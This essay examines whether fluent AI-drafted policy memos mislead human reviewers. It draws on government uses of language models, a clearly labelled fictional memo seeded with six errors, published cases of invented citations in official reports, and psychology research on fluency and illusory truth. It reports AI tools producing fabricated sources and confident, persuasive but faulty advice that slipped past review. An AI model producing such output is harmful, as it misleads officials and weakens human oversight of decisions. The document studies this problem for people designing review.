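# Whether human reviewers are misled by fluent and persuasive AI-written policy memos

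## What the reviewer of a policy memo has to judge

A policy memo is a short document that analyses a public problem and recommends a decision to someone with the authority to take it. Ministers and agency heads base many decisions on such memos. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, now draft some of them in whole or in part, but a human reviewer must still approve, correct or reject each memo before anyone uses it. The worry is that reviewers will accept AI-written memos that are well argued but wrong.

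People often confuse fluency with persuasion. Fluency is how easily a reader can read and understand a text, whether or not it is true. Persuasion is a change in a reader's belief or choice caused by the content or wording of a message. Either can occur without the other. For example, a clumsy memo can still change a minister's mind if it contains one alarming number. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, for whatever reason.

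### What a memo contains and who reads it

British officials call a memo to a minister a submission. The Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers, lists the usual parts: why the minister has to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation, with supporting evidence usually in an annex. American policy schools teach much the same thing. Harvard Kennedy School's *How to Write a Policy Memo* has students begin with a grid of options and the criteria for choosing between them. In its example, a school district with overcrowded classrooms can add desks, hire classroom aides, build, or redraw its boundaries, and the student marks each option for political, operational and financial feasibility. The guide then advises against pasting the grid into the memo as a substitute for good prose. That is sensible for a busy reader,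 but a missing option or criterion would be easiest to notice in the grid.

Reviewers of policy memos are busy. In the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, a former special adviser (a minister's political appointee, who reads submissions before the minister does) recalls receiving between 30 and 50 a day. Another describes about 80 decisions a night, and learning to "pattern match" each paper to what the minister had decided about a similar one months before. Martin Stanley's *Submissions*, a guide for British civil servants, recommends putting the issue and the recommendation first. If the minister finds the advice sensible and the matter is not too contentious, he or she can then glance at the reasons or skip them. Stanley considers this an advantage of the layout, and for most papers it probably is.

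The system copes because different readers do different jobs. Ministers exercise judgement and leave the expertise to officials. According to the Institute, advisers should anticipate the minister's questions, point out omissions and widen the range of options rather than try to master every subject. Both rely on the official who drafted the paper, who has often worked on it for weeks or months. If a model wrote the draft in a minute, that official may know the subject much less well than ministers and advisers assume.

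New Zealand has gone further than most countries in writing down what makes a good policy paper. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025), from a unit in the prime minister's department, sets out 17 elements of quality, and agencies must have a random sample of their papers scored against them. The panels score papers after delivery, so they are not reviewers in the sense above, but their standards are useful evidence of what reviewers look for. Many of the elements concern substance, such as the evidence, the limits of the analysis and the range of options. Another concerns clear and compelling writing, and the description of the top score includes "A polished product". The guide suggests four three-hour sessions for 30 papers, or 24 minutes of joint discussion for each, on top of the members' own reading.

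### Who drafts with language models

In April 2026, British ministers answered parliamentary questions about their departments' use of AI. Rigby (2026), in *Treasury*, wrote that officials use Copilot and an internal tool, HMT-GPT, alongside other evidence and challenge from colleagues, to produce policy drafts. Dearden (2026), in *Department for Business and Trade*, mentioned initial drafts, summaries and research, and quoted the department's rule that "human review/approval of AI tool output is mandatory". Richards (2026), in *Ministry of Justice*, gave a narrower list of brainstorming, clarifying drafts and searching public information.

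New Zealand's Social Investment Agency (SIA, 2026) disclosed that its staff use OpenAI models on a closed platform to draft reports, generate advice and support policy work. In *Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption*, Cassidy (2026) told the prime minister that the leadership of DPMC, which houses the Policy Project, was pursuing "muscular adoption" and had put a basic version of Copilot on every desktop. Official accounts miss some AI use. UNSW's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) found officials using such tools in ways their agencies had not authorised or had even prohibited, and a reviewer is unlikely to hear that a draft was produced this way.

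Some policy institutes outside government are writing their own rules. The Stimson Center's policy for its publications (Stimson 2025) lists drafting text and citation support among the uses of AI and keeps its existing research review in force. India's Observer Research Foundation (ORF) warns its contributors about factual errors and fabricated references. But many institutes that debate how governments should regulate AI have yet to say how they use it themselves, according to On Think Tanks' *Walking the talk* (2026).

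In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) judge that drafting is perhaps what these models currently do best in policymaking. They also warn that fluent, confident output makes errors hard to detect, including made-up sources and figures. They recommend treating all output as unverified until someone has checked it, and making a named person answerable. The British business department's rule is effectively the same. Both approaches therefore depend heavily on how good the check is.

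### Why review is not a test

A programmer can test whether a function adds up invoices correctly by running it on three invoices and comparing the output with a total she has already worked out. The function passes or fails, and she can repeat the test. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, but within those limits the result does not depend on how elegant the code seems to her.

A reviewer judging a memo on whether a country should license AI training has no known correct answer to check it against. Competent people with the same facts will disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Whether licensing drove developers abroad may become clear in five years, after the minister has moved on. If the country licenses and no disaster follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the licence. New Zealand's panels score papers against standards of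 good analysis, and there is probably little else they could do within a year of delivery.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out scientific research with little human direction. It ranks eight kinds of check by how independent each is of the system being checked. Formal proof checkers rank first, executable tests second, checks against cited sources fourth, human expert judgement sixth, and a model's own opinion last. Unlike a proof checker, a human expert can be persuaded to accept a bad argument. The survey covers computational science, so its ranking does not automatically apply to government, though the reason behind the ranking seems to.

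Its discussion of AI systems that design clinical trials comes closest to policy work. Until someone runs the trial, a reviewer of the design can confirm only that the cited evidence is real and that the inference from it is not obviously fallacious. Reviewers of most policy memos are in the same position, except that often nobody will ever test the recommended policy in a trial.

People often disagree about which policy is best, so "wrong" needs a definition that does not depend on the reader's politics. Here, a memo is wrong if it contains an error serious enough to change the advice. A reviewer's dislike of the recommendation does not make the memo wrong.

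### A sample memo with six errors

The memo below is fictional, as are its country, statute, studies and figures. It is about compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, which regulators can use as a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be.

> **To:** Minister for Technology
>
> I recommend that you require developers to hold a licence before they begin any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and I would be grateful for your reply by 12 March. Developers can train models that help attackers break into power and water networks, and the government learns of such a model only when it goes on sale. Marrable and Oyelund (2025) compared nine countries and found that licensing advanced technologies before use cut serious incidents by a third. In the Technology Institute's survey of 212 developers, 68 per cent supported licensing. The duty would fall on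 four firms, and a unit of 15 staff could handle their applications. Section 14 of the Digital Infrastructure Act lets you impose the licence by order, so you need no new bill. Regulators certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and fatal crashes have become rare. Licensing would bring the same discipline to AI. Doing nothing would leave the gap in place, and a voluntary code would be cheap, but firms could leave it at will. Licensing is the only option that binds developers before harm occurs.

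The memo reads well and follows the approved layout, but it contains six errors of two kinds. A reviewer can find a lookup error by checking a single source, figure or legal text. Finding a reasoning error, such as a bad inference or a missing option, requires rebuilding the argument. The table lists the six errors in rough order of the effort needed to find them.

| Error | The truth, in the story | What exposes it | Kind |
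|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Marrable and Oyelund do not exist | A search for the study | Lookup |
| Misreported study | The survey is real, but 68 per cent supported a duty to notify the government; 29 per cent supported licensing | Opening the survey and finding the question | Lookup |
| Wrong count of firms | Eleven firms, because the draft left out foreign developers who train in the country | Obtaining a list of training runs and applying the threshold to it | Lookup |
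| Misread provision | Section 14 covers companies that operate data centres, not developers who rent machines in them | Reading the section with its definitions, probably with a lawyer | Lookup |
| Inference from aviation | Certification depends on conditions that AI training does not meet | Asking why certification works for aircraft | Reasoning |
| Omitted option | A duty to notify the government and hand over safety tests would bind developers at a fraction of the cost | Thinking of the option, then costing it | Reasoning |

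The order depends on the reader. A lawyer who knows the Act would spot the misread section faster than the miscount. The errors that are hardest to detect are also not necessarily the most harmful. Removing the invented study could leave the memo's advice unchanged, while the legal mistake could lead a court to strike down the policy.

The facts in the aviation passage are correct, but its comparison between certifying aircraft and licensing AI training is faulty. Test pilots can fly an aircraft before a regulator certifies it, whereas a licence to train is issued before the model exists, so there is nothing yet to test. A developer who fails to get a licence can also rent machines in another country. A reviewer who checks that regulators certify airliners and that fatal crashes have become rare will confirm both statements without finding either problem.

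A reviewer cannot find the omitted option by checking the memo's sentences, because none of them mentions it. The memo offers three options, including doing nothing and a voluntary code, so it appears to meet the Policy Project's requirement that a paper cover non-regulatory options and doing nothing. The same framework requires a paper to explain why it excludes other options, which would help a reviewer who already suspected that other options existed. Human authors have long exploited this weakness. George Eustice, a former British environment secretary whom the Institute for Government quotes, told ministers never to accept a paper with three options, "two of which don't make any sense at all", and one that officials want.

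Dealing with one error can also expose another or help to hide it. A reviewer who opens the survey to confirm the 68 per cent will read about a duty to notify, and may well ask why the memo leaves it out. A quick check can then lead to the most serious error in the document. But Ding and colleagues describe a recurring failure in which the best-supported part of a piece of work makes an unchecked interpretation seem credible. Suppose a diligent reviewer deletes the invented study and corrects the survey figure, the count and the legal basis. The memo now has accurate references and correctly states that the minister needs a bill. It looks more trustworthy than before, but it still recommends licensing on the basis of a bad analogy and leaves out the cheaper option.

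### The argument, premise by premise

Ordinary review means that colleagues and superiors read a draft in the time they have, without any procedure designed to expose hidden errors. The argument that reviewers will be misled then has seven premises:

1. AI-written memos contain errors that a reader cannot see from the text alone.
2. Readers take polish as a sign of soundness.
3. In AI text, that sign is weak.
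4. AI-written arguments change what readers believe and choose.
5. Officials defer to automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.
6. Reviewers check less as the work seems better.
7. Ordinary review does not make up for all this, and many of the errors survive it.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The first is that reviewers will approve AI-written memos that are well argued but wrong. The second, stronger conclusion is that reviewers will approve them partly because they are well written and well argued.

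The modest conclusion needs only premises 1 and 7. Let *q* be the error rate, the share of drafts with an error serious enough to change the advice, and let *d* be the share of those drafts in which review finds and corrects the error or stops the memo. The share of all drafts that pass review and are still wrong is then

*q* × (1 − *d*).

If, for illustration, one draft in five has a serious error (*q* = 0.2) and review deals with half of those (*d* = 0.5), one draft in ten goes out with a serious error. Premise 1 is that *q* is above zero and that the errors do not show on the page, and premise 7 is that *d* is well below one. Anyone who rejects either premise can reject the conclusion. The argument does not depend on models making more mistakes than officials do.

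Some evidence for premise 1 comes from work close to policy. *EuroExec* (2026) gave six leading models 413 executive decision tasks and found that they fell short of expert judgement. The human answers covered only 33 questions, and the models had no files or search tools, which an official would normally supply, so the gap in an actual department may be smaller. A weaker answer also doesn't necessarily contain a hidden error. The judges needed about five hours to assess six answers to one question, which is more telling for the reviewer's position.

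The stronger conclusion needs further support, which could come from premises 2 and 3 or from premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 only work together. An official who writes clearly about section 14 has usually read it, so it is reasonable for readers to take clarity as a good sign. This habit misleads them only if a model can write just as clearly about a section it has misread. Premise 4 is not enough by itself, because good arguments should persuade readers. It supports the stronger conclusion only if AI-written arguments also move readers towards false conclusions, as the aviation passage might.

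Premise 5 adds support for the modest conclusion but not for the stronger one, since an official can defer to a bare risk score with no prose attached. It also applies only when the reviewer knows, or at least suspects, that a machine produced the advice. Where staff use these tools without permission, a reviewer may not suspect this, and can then still be misled by polish but not by deference to machines.

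Neither conclusion strictly needs premise 6, but it is useful against the most obvious objection, that models keep improving. Suppose *q* halves, from 20 per cent to 10, and reassured reviewers deal with only a quarter of the serious errors instead of half. Then 7.5 per cent of drafts go out with serious errors, down from 10 per cent. With unchanged vigilance, the figure would have fallen to 5 per cent. Better drafting has still helped, but by much less than the fall in *q* suggests. If vigilance collapsed altogether, the figure would stay at 10 per cent and better drafting would not have helped.

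The argument depends most on premise 7, which is also the easiest to attack. Premises 2 to 6 give reasons to expect it, but it could be true without them because reviewers have too little time. It could also be false even if they are all true, because a memo may go to a lawyer who specializes in section 14, a finance official who wants to know why 15 staff are enough, and an adviser whose job is to ask which options the minister has not been offered. Each of them might be taken in by the prose and still catch the problem they are looking for. This is a serious objection for lookup errors, since a patient junior official could catch most of those in the sample memo in an afternoon, although governments have published documents whose false sources nobody caught. The objection is much weaker for the missing option, because these reviewers may have no particular reason to think of a duty to notify.

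## Published government documents whose false sources passed review

Invented sources are among the easiest errors to expose. Since 2025, journalists, academics and lawyers have found apparently invented sources in documents published by governments in Australia, Canada, South Africa and the United States, and by an agency of the European Union. Most of these documents are much longer than a policy memo, but somebody in authority released each of them, so they are still relevant to the premise that ordinary review lets errors through.

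### Admitted use of AI

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the country's welfare system, and check whether the underlying computer system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Emails and letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* record that on 22 August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. Deloitte had cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either.

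Another false reference was less obvious. Terry Carney had written an article on automation and social security for the journal Deloitte named, but under a different title. According to the journalist, Deloitte cited him to support a point about modular software design, when he was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer who checked only whether Carney had written for that journal would have accepted the reference.

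Deloitte then told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, complained that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. Deloitte corrected the references, rewrote its summary of the case and maintained that its findings were unaffected. In an apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

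Press accounts of the refund differ, partly because they use different currencies. Rishniw asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. The finance department gave a Senate hearing the same figure to the dollar, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A DEWR spokesperson later confirmed the payment to CFO Dive, which reported the same sum in US dollars, as US$63,000. Deloitte returned about 22 per cent of a contract worth roughly A$440,000.

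In November 2025 The Independent, a local news site, reported that a health workforce plan by Deloitte's Canadian firm for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador also had at least four false citations. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, and it too stood by its recommendations.

More people handled South Africa's draft national AI policy. Officials in the communications department drafted it and Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department published it for comment on 10 April. About two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. The department at first maintained that the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft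 on 26 April. He called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", according to TechCentral.

A month later he spoke more firmly, telling a parliamentary committee that there had been "a massive oversight" and that the use of AI had not been disclosed (TechAfrica News, *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal*, 2026). The department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and had recruited seven unpaid experts to review the draft and verify its references. The Citizen (2026) gave January 2027 as the new target for public comment. ITWeb reported that committee members were not satisfied with the department's account of what had gone wrong.

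ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has admitted using AI in its reports, but only for "minor editorial revisions". Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany became suspicious of two reports because some passages seemed inconclusive and many links did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which took the count from Der Spiegel. One supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft itself calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggests that the link was false and had not simply stopped working when a website changed. ENISA accepted responsibility and blamed human errors, but it is hard to see how minor editorial revisions alone could have introduced the false links.

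One of the two was presumably *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the agency's annual threat report, published in October 2025. In it, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank the EU's network of incident-response teams, a network of national liaison officers and the members of a partnership programme for "feedback and validation". A log on the last page lists changes in December 2025 and January 2026, both described only as "References edited".

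### Suspected use of AI

In the American cases, the use of AI is inferred. In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A review of the first version counted 522 references. The Washington Post found that some of the report's references appeared to be AI-generated, according to a later HealthDay article. The report also misdescribed real studies that it cited, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), which treats the use of AI as speculation.

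A year later, Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), was in court over new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The conditions required recipients to promote "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject. Two counties, a sex-education charity and a branch of Planned Parenthood had sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, declared that five of the seven articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals.

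*The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026) reports that the real articles did not support HHS's claims either. For example, HHS cited an article about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners when discussing how adolescents make decisions about sex. Crosscheck is a little-known outlet, but the judge also wrote that some of the studies did not appear to support HHS's points.

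The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in its opinion of 19 August 2026. The remark describes the pattern of errors, and the court did not find that HHS had used AI. It was ruling at an early stage, on evidence from the plaintiffs that the government had barely answered. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Cooper (2026) stopped HHS from implementing the new policy while the case continues, but declined to restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled.

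### Why the scandals give no error rate

When a reviewer catches an invented study, the author deletes it and reporters don't hear about it. The number of scandals is therefore the product of four factors: how many documents governments publish or prepare, what share of the drafts contain a false source, what share of those get past review, and what share of those an outsider notices and reports. Only the number of scandals is visible, and very different combinations of the four factors could produce it.

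The number of published documents found to contain invented sources does not show how well review works, because it also depends on how many drafts contained them and how many of the missed cases outsiders found. Suppose governments prepare 10,000 documents with AI. If 2 per cent of the drafts contain an invented source and review catches 97 per cent of those, six get through, and outsiders might find all six. If 20 per cent contain one and review catches only 40 per cent of those, 1,200 get through, but outsiders would still find only six if they caught one in 200.

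This selection also explains why outsiders (a newspaper, a welfare academic, university researchers and opposing lawyers) found the errors. An error that officials catch before publication cannot become this kind of scandal, so the discoverer will nearly always be an outsider. These cases are therefore not evidence that outsiders check better than officials do.

About 5 per cent of the footnotes in one ENISA report were wrong, as were 9 per cent of the references in the South African draft and five of the seven that HHS cited on body literacy. These figures can't replace the error rate *q*, because they come from documents bad enough to be reported and are calculated per reference, while *q* is calculated per draft. Officials also made up or mangled references before language models existed, so even a sound figure for AI-assisted documents would mean little without one for documents that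 people wrote unaided. An auditor could get both figures by randomly sampling each kind of document and opening every reference.

It is also unclear how many of the false references were serious enough to change the advice. A DEWR spokesman said that there were "no changes to the recommendations", while a critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. Deloitte's assurance is worth something, but less than the name "Independent Review" suggests, because Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review. If the recommendations do stand without the false references, the errors in the Australian case escaped review in a document whose advice may have been right. Malatsi, by contrast, said that the failure had compromised the integrity of his own draft. Neither the spokesman's statement nor Malatsi's settles whether correct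 references would have led to different advice.

### Where the reasoning errors are

Nearly all the errors in these stories are lookup errors, partly because outsiders can prove them. A journalist can establish in an hour, without access to the department's files, that a book does not exist, and the author can hardly dispute it. A bad inference is harder to prove because its author can defend it, readers will disagree about it, and nothing about it suggests that AI wrote it. The shortage of reasoning errors in the news is therefore not evidence that AI-assisted documents contain few of them, or many.

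The HHS case is a partial exception, because in litigation people are paid to find flaws in the other side's argument. American law reserves one class of these grants for replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. HHS made body literacy a condition of those grants too, while acknowledging a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". The U.S. District Court pointed out that nobody can replicate a programme that has never been run, a contradiction that checking whether cited articles exist would not have exposed.

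HHS also told recipients to let parents withdraw their children from particular activities. It cited a real Supreme Court decision about schools but did not explain why that ruling should govern programmes that often run outside them. This resembles the aviation passage in the sample memo, which drew a faulty comparison from correct facts. HHS officials could easily have made both mistakes without a model's help, so the mistakes are not evidence about AI. They do show that exposing reasoning errors took lawyers with a strong motive and a judge with the power to demand an explanation. Cooper also found the policy vague in places and saw no acknowledgement that it departed from earlier practice. Most of these objections would still apply if all seven articles were genuine.

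Crosscheck connects the two kinds of error, arguing that HHS's false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and there was none to cite. If that is right, an invented source can be a sign that the argument itself lacks support, and a reviewer who only deletes the footnote will leave the unsupported argument in place. One case is too few to say whether this is common.

### Absent review and misled review

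A simpler explanation of these cases than fluent prose is that nobody opened the sources. Deloitte has more or less said so. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance as well as the drafters. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the ENISA reports, told the press that a single click would have been enough.

The reviewers of these documents most likely opened very few of the cited sources, or none. Six of the 67 references in the South African draft were false, so a reviewer who opened ten at random, and would have recognised a false one on opening it, had about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the ENISA report, where 26 of 492 footnotes were bad, ten checks would have given a 42 per cent chance and twenty a 67 per cent chance. For HHS's seven articles, opening two at random would have given a 95 per cent chance of exposing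 a problem. Several people normally see documents like these before release, and if each of them had opened even a handful of sources, the errors would probably have come out.

Deference to machines does not explain the Australian and South African cases well, because DEWR did not know that Deloitte had used AI on its citations, and the South African drafters had not disclosed their use of it. DEWR may well have deferred to Deloitte. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from the firm. But departments trusted expensive consultants long before those consultants used AI.

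Malatsi told the committee that, before the exposure, much of the substance of his draft "had not been widely contested". This is weak evidence that readers found the arguments convincing, because the comment period had run for only about two weeks out of two months, and a technology investor, Stafford Masie, had already published an open letter attacking the draft's priorities.

These cases show that false sources can reach publication, but they don't make clear whether reviewers were misled or there was no review. The writing was partly to blame only if it misled reviewers. Polish may be one reason nobody checked the references. A full set of neatly formatted footnotes looks like the work of someone who has read the sources, so a busy reviewer may reasonably decide to spend the time elsewhere. But if checking the references was nobody's job, a clumsy draft with the same false sources would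 also have got through.

If polish matters, reviewers should open more sources when a draft is badly written, whereas if the review procedure is at fault, the quality of the writing should make little difference. Neither the Australian correspondence nor the South African minister's account records which references anyone opened or how long the review took. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher would have to give reviewers well and badly written drafts containing the same errors and count the sources they open.

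## How ease of reading affects belief in what is read

Psychologists have run a simpler version of that experiment for decades. They show people the same claim in an easy and a difficult form, or show it once and then again, and ask how true it seems. Most of the claims are one sentence long, many participants are students, and the researchers record a quick judgement rather than how many sources participants open. Even so, these experiments are the natural place to start examining the argument's second premise, that readers take polish as a sign of soundness.

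### How a feeling of ease becomes a belief

Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. Wording affects it, but so do factors unrelated to wording. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between a figure and its background, the readability of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

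Ease of reading is usually thought to affect belief by making a claim feel familiar. Claims a reader has met before are easy to take in, so a claim that is easy to take in can feel familiar. If she can neither confirm nor rule it out from memory, she treats that feeling as a reason to think it true. She goes wrong if the ease came from something other than having met the claim before, such as good printing, and she doesn't notice.

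Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If it applied equally to a reviewer who would otherwise approve half of a set of doubtful memos, she would approve about 55 per cent of them when they were easy to read.

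Repetition has a larger effect. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students came to find the repeated statements more credible, whether they were true or false, but not the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results tend to go unpublished. Individual results varied widely.

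Ease may not account for all of the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues describe a compatible explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a claim mentions, so the claim seems more coherent the next time. The figure of 0.37 is therefore probably too high for a well-written memo that somebody reads once, and the colour experiment is a better guide. Repetition still matters in a government department, because an official can ask a model for a memo, a summary and a set of speaking notes, and an adviser who reads all three will see any wrong figure they share three times.

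Believing familiar claims may serve people well most of the time. A formal model in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* implies that people form more accurate beliefs by giving repeated statements more credit, provided the source of the statements usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. Officials whom a minister trusts are normally sources of this kind.

### Long words and a failing printer

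Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested passages, which are closer to memos than single sentences are. He took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version he replaced every third one. He then asked 71 Stanford undergraduates to read one excerpt each and decide whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully altered versions −2.1.

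Replacing words using a thesaurus can distort a passage's meaning as well as make it harder to read, so Oppenheimer also tested the reverse. When he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with short ones, students rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the original. Students also preferred the simpler of two published translations of Descartes, whether or not they knew who had written it. Putting an essay in a hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04.

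These results are weaker than they look. Oppenheimer reports that the comparison of the three versions of the personal statements is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test statistic he gives corresponds to about 9 per cent, although a simpler test of the trend is significant. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test. All four experiments found effects in the same direction. A bigger problem for the present argument is that the students rated the author or the application, not the truth of what the author had written, and a reviewer may think a drafter very intelligent and still check the memo's claims.

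In a fifth experiment, Oppenheimer waited until his department's printer was low on toner and printed an essay in faint, streaky type. The 27 students rated the author as *more* intelligent when the page was streaky, at 5.0 against 4.0. His explanation is that they could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it. If readers can also correct for ease, a reviewer who knows that a model wrote a memo might attribute its smoothness to the model and discount it. An experiment with 27 students is weak evidence for this, but another experiment lends it some support. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease with falsehood, and found this harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. This kind of correction would not help a reviewer who does not know that a model was involved.

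Small changes of wording may make hardly any difference to belief. In 2010 the psychologists Hansen and Wänke reported that people were more inclined to believe the false claim "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". The difference across all their statements was 0.48 standard deviations, but they had only 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment twice, each time with about five times as many people. They found differences of 0.08 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. These experiments compared concrete with abstract wording, which is not quite the same as comparing easy with difficult wording, but the smaller differences in the repeats are a reason not to rely heavily on one small study of style.

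### What knowledge and attention to accuracy change

Researchers in this field choose statements that participants are unlikely to know about. A reviewer usually knows something about a memo's subject, but that knowledge may not protect her. Ye and colleagues report that repetition raises belief even among people who have the relevant knowledge, though not reliably for extremely implausible claims. One explanation, from Fazio and colleagues, is that the feeling of ease takes precedence over what people know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this explanation, using new data from 324 people that favour a model in which knowledge comes first.

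If the newer model is right, a lawyer who knows the Digital Infrastructure Act will not believe the sample memo's claim about section 14 just because it is easy to read. But she probably has no idea how many firms train models above the threshold, so on that claim she is in much the same position as a student reading about Osorno. Reviewers are specialists in at most parts of a memo, and their knowledge will protect them only on those parts.

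Telling people to judge accuracy has a clearer effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied people who review problematic posts for technology companies. They asked 199 of these moderators to rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later to rate the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. The moderators rated 45.3 per cent of the new headlines as true and 48.5 per cent of the repeated ones. In another experiment, with 239 moderators, repetition did not raise belief in the false headlines among those who judged accuracy from the start. Larger samples of the public in India and the Philippines gave the same result.

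Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, discuss one reason why judging a claim on first reading might help. People may store a "true" or "false" tag with the claim, which they can retrieve later instead of relying on how familiar it feels. A warning can also help. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that repetition had less effect on people who expected some of the statements to be false. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude that warnings make people more sceptical as they take a claim in.

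The effect on the moderators depended on the question they had in mind when they first read the headline. Their occupation did not protect them. A special adviser sorting 40 submissions by urgency is asking something closer to "is this interesting?" than "is this true?", and he has already seen a doubtful claim once by the time he returns to it.

An instruction to judge accuracy has two limits. It stops repetition from making a claim more believable, but it gives the reader no new information, and one who wrongly decides at first sight that Marrable and Oyelund's study sounds right may remember that mistaken judgement. The instruction also may not stop readers from favouring claims that are easy to read when they first see them. Reber and Schwarz asked their students directly whether each statement was true, and the students still favoured the legible ones.

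### Wording, tone and length

When people call a memo well written, they may mean that it is easy to read, that it sounds sure of itself, or that it gives plenty of detail. These are different properties, and readers have different reasons to respond to them. The sample memo tells the minister that section 14 "lets you impose the licence by order, so you need no new bill". A drafter could change that sentence in three ways:

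- **Clumsier wording:** "Imposition of the licence by order is a course of which section 14 permits the adoption, the need for a new bill not thereby arising."
- **A less confident tone:** "I think section 14 lets you impose the licence by order, so you probably need no new bill."
- **More detail:** "Section 14, which your predecessor used for two earlier orders, lets you impose the licence by order, so you need no new bill and can act before the summer."

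Only the clumsy version makes exactly the same claim as the original. The hedge changes how strongly the drafter commits to the claim, and the extra detail adds claims about earlier orders and timing. Readers can therefore reasonably give some weight to tone and detail, if drafters sound sure only when they have grounds to be and give details only when they have looked them up.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the tone and length of AI answers separately. They had three language models answer multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and asked members of the public how likely each answer was to be right. In the main comparison, 179 people read answers in nine styles. The answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, an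 early OpenAI model, the typical long explanation was 115 words and the typical short one was 34.

Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the phrase "I am sure" was no evidence that an answer was right. Participants' confidence in the answers still rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", and it also rose with the length of the explanation.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by how often a participant had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, and the statistical test supported there being no real difference between the two.

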